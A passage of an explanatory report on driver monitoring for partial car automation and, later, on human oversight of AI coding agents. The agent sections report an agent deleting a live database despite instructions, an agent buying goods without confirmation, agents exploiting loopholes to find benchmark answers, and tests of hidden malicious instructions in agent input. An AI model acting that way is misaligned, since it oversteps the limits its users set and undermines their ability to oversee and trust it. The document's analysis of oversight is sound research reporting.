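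The study was small and had no comparison group with a different kind of monitoring. The researchers didn't stage any failures, so they couldn't test whether the drivers would have caught one. The system in the study also monitored drivers with a torque sensor, while Tesla now uses a camera in the cabin. However, the third group in the IIHS's Volvo trial drove with improved attention reminders and was still distracted more than 30 percent of the time with the system on. The researchers had recruited that group because they drove a lot on highways, so they couldn't tell whether the new reminders had made a difference.

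### Letting the driver steer

Some systems discourage the driver from sharing the steering. If she moves a Tesla slightly off center while Autopilot is steering, lane centering switches off and she has to turn it on again. General Motors' Super Cruise also stops steering, and resumes only after she returns to the middle of the lane and lets go of the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on and let her choose the car's position in the lane, which the IIHS calls cooperative steering.

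The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of these four kinds of system. The owners watched videos of a highway drive from behind the wheel of their own make of car. In one video, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In another, the pickup weaved in and out of its lane.

Owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent less likely than owners of other systems to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely while passing the weaving one. These are relative figures, so if 50 of 100 owners of other systems would have stayed hands-off beside the weaving pickup, about 26 of 100 owners of cooperative systems would have. For an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about their hands.

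Most owners believed that their system allowed shared steering, whether or not it did, so the difference in their answers probably came from habit rather than knowledge of the design. The IIHS suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on. But owners chose their cars, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways. Owners also described what they would do, and nobody observed what they did.

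The virtual-reality experiment in the previous section gives some behavioral support for this, since drivers who shared the steering reacted sooner when the car went wrong. The NTSB also cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that systems that yield more easily to the driver's hands hold the lane less precisely but keep her more engaged. She can feel that the steering is imperfect, so she is less inclined to let the car steer unsupervised.

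That benefit disappears if the driver isn't holding the wheel. BlueCruise allowed shared steering in both Ford crashes, but one driver wasn't touching the wheel and the other seemed to be resting her forearms on it.

### Showing what the car has seen

A driver could catch a silent failure more easily if she could see what the car had missed. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that projected information onto the view ahead. One group saw colored boxes around the people, vehicles and signs that the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

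Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alert, but the pedestrian might have no box around him, or the green line might run straight through him.

The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the analysis suggests that this improved their takeovers. The planned path did more to build trust, which may not help when the car is about to hit someone.

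Only about a dozen drivers used each of the four kinds of display. They also met six failures in one session, so they had good reason to study the display. On an ordinary commute, a driver might see thousands of correct boxes before one was missing, and she would have to notice the pedestrian herself before she could notice that he had no box. These displays can help a driver who is already looking at the road, but they may do little for one who is reading her phone.

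A display of the car's confidence can also mislead drivers, because a system can report high confidence when it is wrong. Ford's monitoring system, for example, reported fairly high confidence that the San Antonio driver was attentive. Drivers in Hopkins's simulator experiment did better when they could see the automation's reliability, but the display was accurate.

### Prompts and built-in limits

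A car could also tell the driver where to look. If its map shows a work zone ahead, it could warn her that stopped vehicles are more likely there and that it may not brake for them. Such a warning would make a random failure more predictable, closer to the lane-centering failure that happens only in tunnels. Hopkins found that drivers responded sooner when there were signs of trouble outside the car, which suggests that warnings could help, though the study did not test them. The car would have to give warnings selectively, or drivers would learn to ignore them.

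The NTSB noted that BlueCruise did not reduce the speeding it allowed or shorten its alert times in the Philadelphia work zone. A car that made these changes would enforce its limits as well as describe them. Ford already does this in part by confining hands-free driving to its mapped Blue Zones, a restriction the NTSB praised because it doesn't depend on the driver's cooperation. But the hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB called "clearly excessive".

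Ford also offers a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In the Philadelphia work zone, where the posted limit was 45 mph, that setting could have let the car travel at 65 mph. A car braking hard from 65 mph needs about 173 feet to stop, more than twice the distance it needs from 45 mph.

The great advantage of enforced limits over monitoring is that drivers can't satisfy them with a nudge of the steering wheel or a glance at the road. They work only for conditions the car can recognize, though. The car can reliably identify a city street from a map, but it has to detect fog with its own sensors.

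### Should the feature do less?

In its 2020 recommendations, the IIHS argues against automatic lane changes and overtaking without the driver's input, even where the car can perform them safely, because a driver who only flicks a lever is more likely to lose track of surrounding traffic.

The NTSB cites evidence that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving when a later version of a manufacturer's system steered for longer without interruption. This fits the simulator study in which drivers watched more closely when their emergency braking was less sensitive. But deliberately limiting a feature also makes it less helpful. Leaving out automatic lane changes seems easier to justify than making emergency braking worse, since drivers can change lanes themselves whenever they like.

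Tesla recently added Automatic Collision Evasion, which monitors for driver mistakes and can switch on Full Self-Driving while a person is driving, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). It acts if braking alone may not prevent a frontal collision, or if the driver seems inattentive or appears to have switched the system off by accident. The collision function works only on highways below 85 mph, when the road isn't slippery and the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists.

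As a backup for someone who is driving, this resembles emergency braking and could be valuable. It offers less protection when Full Self-Driving fails to detect a stopped truck, because the backup presumably uses the same cameras.

### What the rules require

Regulators and rating organizations ask for different amounts of monitoring, and only some of them can compel a manufacturer to provide it.

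| Rule or rating | Binding? | What it asks for | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS safeguard ratings | No | Monitoring of gaze and hands, escalating alerts, a safe stop, shared steering | No system rated good |
| Euro NCAP top rating | No | Eye tracking that also detects short glances and phone use | In use |
| EU distraction warnings | Yes | Gaze monitoring, with or without automation | Covers all new vehicles since July |
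| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, where it applies | A driver who supervises and stays responsible | In use, including for Tesla |
| NTSB recommendations | No | Detection of repeated glances and phones, with earlier alerts | Sent in April |
| China's GB 47955-2026 | Yes | A touch-sensing wheel and cabin monitoring | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

For a good rating, the IIHS also requires that drivers can't use the automation above 80 mph or with emergency braking switched off. Of the 14 systems it lists, it rated one acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's BlueCruise was poor overall, partly because it works with emergency braking off, but no system scored higher for driver monitoring. The ratings cover cars up to the 2024 model year, so they don't describe the newest software.

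The United States has no binding standard for driver monitoring. In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require systems that add up a driver's short glances away from the road and can tell whether the driver is looking at the road or a phone. It asked Ford to make the same changes, to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, and to limit speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds. The NTSB can't compel any of them to act. NHTSA is researching driver monitoring and has told the NTSB that it has the expertise to write a standard.

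China's rules will affect a very large market, as 70 percent of new passenger cars there have combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard also covers data recording, instructions and user training. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) adds that authorities will test cars on tracks and roads and review documents. City News Service links the change to crashes such as one in Jiangxi Province in October 2025. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds when the car hit a broken-down semi-trailer, killing a family of three.

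UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under this regulation on April 10, after 18 months of testing, according to The Next Web (2026). Other European countries have since recognized the approval, but Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) reports that an EU-wide vote has moved from October to December at the earliest.

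### What Tesla asks of its drivers

Tesla's instructions require the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over at any moment. In the United States, she may keep her hands off the wheel at any speed as long as the cabin camera detects that she is paying attention. In Europe, where the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, the Dutch regulator RDW has approved a stricter version. This version warns drivers earlier, requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (81 mph), and counts distraction during a maneuver as a full violation, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

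UA.News reports that Tesla has instead relaxed its reminders in the United States, and that chief executive Elon Musk said in late 2025 that whether drivers could text would depend on the traffic. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states. A reporter for Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.2.1 texting and driving* looked at his phone for about five seconds at a time and got no alert in light or moderate traffic. His test was brief and informal, but it suggests that a driver could repeatedly look away for about as long as the Ford allowed.

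Tesla Mag's *FSD V15* describes changes to driver monitoring in software that began reaching American owners in November 2026. The camera now copes better with sunglasses and caps, which should reduce needless warnings. Monitoring is also less strict in the faster driving profiles, although drivers have less time to correct a mistake at higher speeds.

The company's publicity can undercut its instructions too. In September, Musk shared a video of a 98-year-old owner who trusted the system so much that he no longer felt he had to watch every intersection (Playtech, *Elon Musk promovează cazul unui șofer de 98 de ani*, 2026).

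In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and the crash in Katy shows why a driver's first account isn't enough to establish that it was.

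### Is supervised driving safer?

People who object to "nagging" have a reasonable complaint, since about half of the warnings in the Autopilot study went to drivers with a hand on the wheel. A driver who gets an alert while watching the road learns only how to silence it. Some also argue that the warnings are unnecessary because driving with the system is already safer than driving without it. Tesla claims that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was 4.1 times less likely to crash than manual driving over 100 million kilometers in Europe, but the IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

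Tesla's figure compares driving with the system on to driving by hand. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so more often on easier roads. Suppose easy roads produce 25 crashes per 100 million kilometers, hard roads produce 200, and the system makes no difference on either. If drivers do 95 percent of their assisted driving but only 35 percent of their manual driving on easy roads, they have about 34 crashes per 100 million kilometers with the system on and about 139 with it off. Assisted driving then looks 4.1 times safer only because more of it takes place on easy roads.

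These numbers are invented, and Tesla's system may well prevent crashes. To show that it does, Tesla would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads, and count a crash against the system if the driver took over just before the crash. Playtech notes that critics and authorities have disputed the company's methods.

Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its supervising driver together. If they crash less often than a driver alone, that is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't show that the car would be safe with less supervision. The driver may be preventing many of the crashes that the car appears to avoid on its own.

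Tesla also reports that its latest software improved the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold. A true 25-fold fall in dangerous failures would outweigh even the complete loss of attention in the earlier example. But Tesla Mag points out that this is an internal measure with no published method. If the measure depends on drivers stepping in, it would also improve if drivers stopped noticing the software's mistakes.

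The Dutch approval doesn't settle the question either. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* calls the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", but doesn't compare it with manual driving. *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that in April RDW had called it "safer" than those systems. Both times, RDW gave strict driver monitoring as the reason. RDW has also said that the American version is not comparable to the European one.

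## Does the same hold for AI assistants that write code or carry out tasks?

A programmer can ask an AI *agent* to fix a bug, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until it reports that the job is done. As in a Level 2 car, the software does most of the work and a person remains responsible for the result.

The Irish Times' 2024 column *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* describes how drivers lose concentration under partial automation, and warns that other industries are adopting "co-pilots" for everyone from coders to doctors. Endsley tells the columnist that automation is "like giving people a sedative". But the column's evidence comes only from cars.

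*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Tesla's Autopilot as a case study in over-reliance on AI. It distinguishes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows the automation's wrong directions. A driver who doesn't brake for a car the system missed makes an error of omission, while someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI assistant makes an error of commission.

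People made errors of commission, in which they act on a system's wrong output, long before AI assistants existed. Faulty accounting software at Britain's Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. According to Kahn and colleagues, users accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong.

### Recruiters with a better assistant

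In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes office workers less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick candidates to interview based only on math ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's actual result on a math test. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

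Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, and 100 percent of the time, and their instructions told them roughly how accurate theirs was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 more without feedback. The table gives his estimates for those 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

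| Help from AI | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, and compares the recruiters to drivers who stop paying attention in self-driving cars. He has good evidence that recruiters with a better AI made less effort. Those with the 75 percent AI spent about one and a half times as long on each application as those with no AI, and the gap was even larger between them and those with a better AI.

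The evidence for worse decisions is weak. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI were right only one percentage point more often than those with the 85 percent AI, and a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. The difference comes close to statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also counts the recruiters' confidence.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this result would replicate. He also points out that recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI would have done much better by accepting every recommendation. Those with the perfect AI were told it was more than 99 percent accurate and could have been right every time by following it, but they were wrong about 15 percent of the time.

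These recruiters needed to defer to the AI more, whereas a driver's problem is deferring too much. Checking an assistant's work helps only if the person checking can recognize its errors. A driver who looks up can recognize a stop sign almost every time, so stepping in nearly always helps. A recruiter who is right only 72 percent of the time without the AI often can't tell which recommendations are wrong, and may replace a good one with a bad one.

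Harvard's HBS AI Institute has since presented the experiment as a lesson about agents that write code and manage inboxes. But the recruiters in the experiment got one recommendation at a time, and the AI never acted on their behalf.

### The same average, a different amount of checking

Suppose a manager tells an assistant never to put an account number in an email to a customer, and it obeys 99 times in 100. She has to read all hundred emails to find the one that contains a number, just as a driver has to watch all hundred stop signs. She could read far fewer if the assistant made this mistake only when it quoted an earlier message, or if it reliably flagged the emails that might break her rule.

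Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy hides the difference between consistent and random failures. An assistant that always fails at the same ten of a hundred routine tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random. But a user who knows the first assistant well can do those ten tasks herself and let it do the other 90 without supervision, much as a driver can take over from lane centering that fails only in tunnels.

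The Princeton researchers borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields to divide reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task turn out the same way | An agent approves an insurance claim, then rejects an identical one |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults and small changes | It understands "I want to cancel my subscription" but not "please end my plan" |
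| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be right | It is equally confident about right and wrong answers |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results | It deletes a database that it had orders to leave alone |

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

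### Can an assistant flag its own mistakes?

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues waited until each agent had finished a task, asked how confident it was, and scored the answers in three ways.

*Calibration* measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed about 80 percent of the time. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. If one success and one failure are picked at random, it is the chance that the success has the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* combines the two. If *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

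1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that is 90 percent confident loses 0.01 on a task it gets right and 0.81 on one it gets wrong.

The manager needs an assistant that reports lower confidence when it is more likely to break her rule, a property called discrimination. An assistant that obeys her rule 99 times in 100 and always reports 99 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her decide which emails to read.

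The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The models attempted 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds. Each model tried each task five times. Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but on the general tasks they were mostly worse at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures.

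Those results date from February 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The update also closed several loopholes that had let agents find the answers to the general tasks, and corrected the formula for consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is now

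(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The old formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the consistency figures from February were too low.

The main finding held after these corrections. The new models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the general tasks. The most accurate of the 15 agents in the tracker got 80 percent of tasks right, but its discrimination was only 0.54. The highest discrimination score was 0.75, which could help a user decide what to check first but is far too low for her to skip checking the rest.

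The contrast between accuracy and reliability is partly due to scale. The lowest-ranked agent in the tracker has an accuracy of 17 percent and a reliability score of 0.69, so accuracy has much more room to rise. The top-ranked agent has 70 percent fewer failures than the lowest-ranked one, and its shortfall from a perfect reliability score is 58 percent smaller, so the two measures differ less than they first appear to. The tests cover only two kinds of task, and the tracker doesn't include later models such as Claude Opus 5.

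### How checking changes with experience

Researchers can watch people's checking habits develop with coding agents, because the software can log every approval. Anthropic published such a study of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

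Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code's default settings required approval for every action. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start and changed the settings once they knew how. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

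*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents submitted to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, from about 1.0 per review to 0.8.

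Over the same months, approval rates for human-written code in those projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments on code often point out problems, so a reviewer who finds fewer problems will write fewer comments, even if she inspects the code as carefully as before. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

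### One dangerous command

A planted error tests attention more directly. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it.

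Anthropic used the result to argue for "auto mode", in which software, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. If the developers' mistakes were independent of the software's, asking them to approve each action as well would have reduced the share that got through from 11 to about 9.5 percent.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and paid testers may care less about a dangerous command than people working on their own projects do. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. In a test Anthropic commissioned, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agent read, and all 720 attempts failed. Those attempts used only 72 different scenarios, so by the rule of three, attacks could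 still succeed in as many as 4 percent of similar scenarios.

### Complacency or good judgment?

A developer who approves an action without reading it may be complacent, or she may have learned which actions are safe. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, because nobody can call her complacent without knowing how closely she ought to check.

Reading code closely is not always worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose it costs $50 of a developer's time to read a change closely, one change in a hundred contains a serious error, and she would notice half of those errors. Reading is then worthwhile only if an error that gets through costs more than $10,000 on average. She might therefore reasonably skim a script that she will use once but read every line of a payroll system. For a driver, by contrast, a glance at the road costs a few cents and reveals many kinds of failure at once.

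Developers should give agents more freedom on low-risk work than on high-risk work, but how much they give seems to depend more on personal habit than on the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that the amount of freedom varied much more from one developer to another than from one activity to another.

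Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password by reading the wrong file. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more.

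The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers who don't represent developers in general. Together with the planted command, though, it suggests that many people approve actions out of habit. It is harder to tell whether experienced users have also become careless about the code itself, because interruption rates don't show how many mistakes users missed. Researchers could plant errors in the work of new and experienced users and compare how many each group caught.

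### Minutes instead of seconds

Developers can supervise an agent in several ways that drivers can't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites four forms of oversight identified in interviews: setting limits in advance, planning the work together, monitoring the agent in real time, and reviewing the result afterwards. A Level 2 driver depends mainly on real-time monitoring and has a second or two to act on what she sees, while a developer can review an agent's code hours later.

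She can also run automated tests, which check thousands of cases without relying on her attention, and restore the previous version if something breaks. Of the four conditions for inattention, the tests address the need for something other than the user to catch the failure, and restoring the old version reduces the harm.

Checking afterwards also makes sampling useful. A driver who watches only half the stop signs can't go back to the ones she missed. A clerk whose assistant has filled in 1,000 records can check 300 at random and, if she finds an error, go back through the rest. If all 300 are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 percent for the error rate.

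An agent can send an email, spend money or delete files before anyone reviews what it has done. In early 2025, a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking him to confirm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. A carmaker can also set limits and show drivers what the car has detected, but it can't make a crash reversible.

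Some of an agent's errors are also much harder to see than a missed stop sign. A driver sees the car miss the sign and knows it should have stopped. A program can pass all its tests and still give the wrong answer on the last day of a leap year if nobody thought to test that date. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. They also cite developers who found an agent's code hard to follow and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct.

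### Seventy steps

Agents increasingly do long tasks, in which errors add up over the steps as they do over a commuter's stop signs. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, its chance of completing 70 steps without a mistake is

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495

or about one half. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.986 percent of steps right, which is almost two more of Karpathy's nines.

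Those assumptions are often wrong. An agent can run its code, see an error message and fix the problem, so many mistakes never reach the final result. Errors also tend to cluster. One run may have dozens of errors because the agent misunderstood the request at the start, while another has none. For the same average number of errors per task, clustering makes a flawless run more likely and a bad run worse.

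People can also break the task into stages. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred the agent to check in with them at key milestones. Suppose a developer reviews the work after every ten steps, and finds and fixes nine out of ten faulty stages. The chance that the 70-step task ends without an error rises from about 50 to about 93 percent, with only seven reviews. That depends on her ability to recognize a faulty stage, and 13 of the 21 users worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which was the most common concern.
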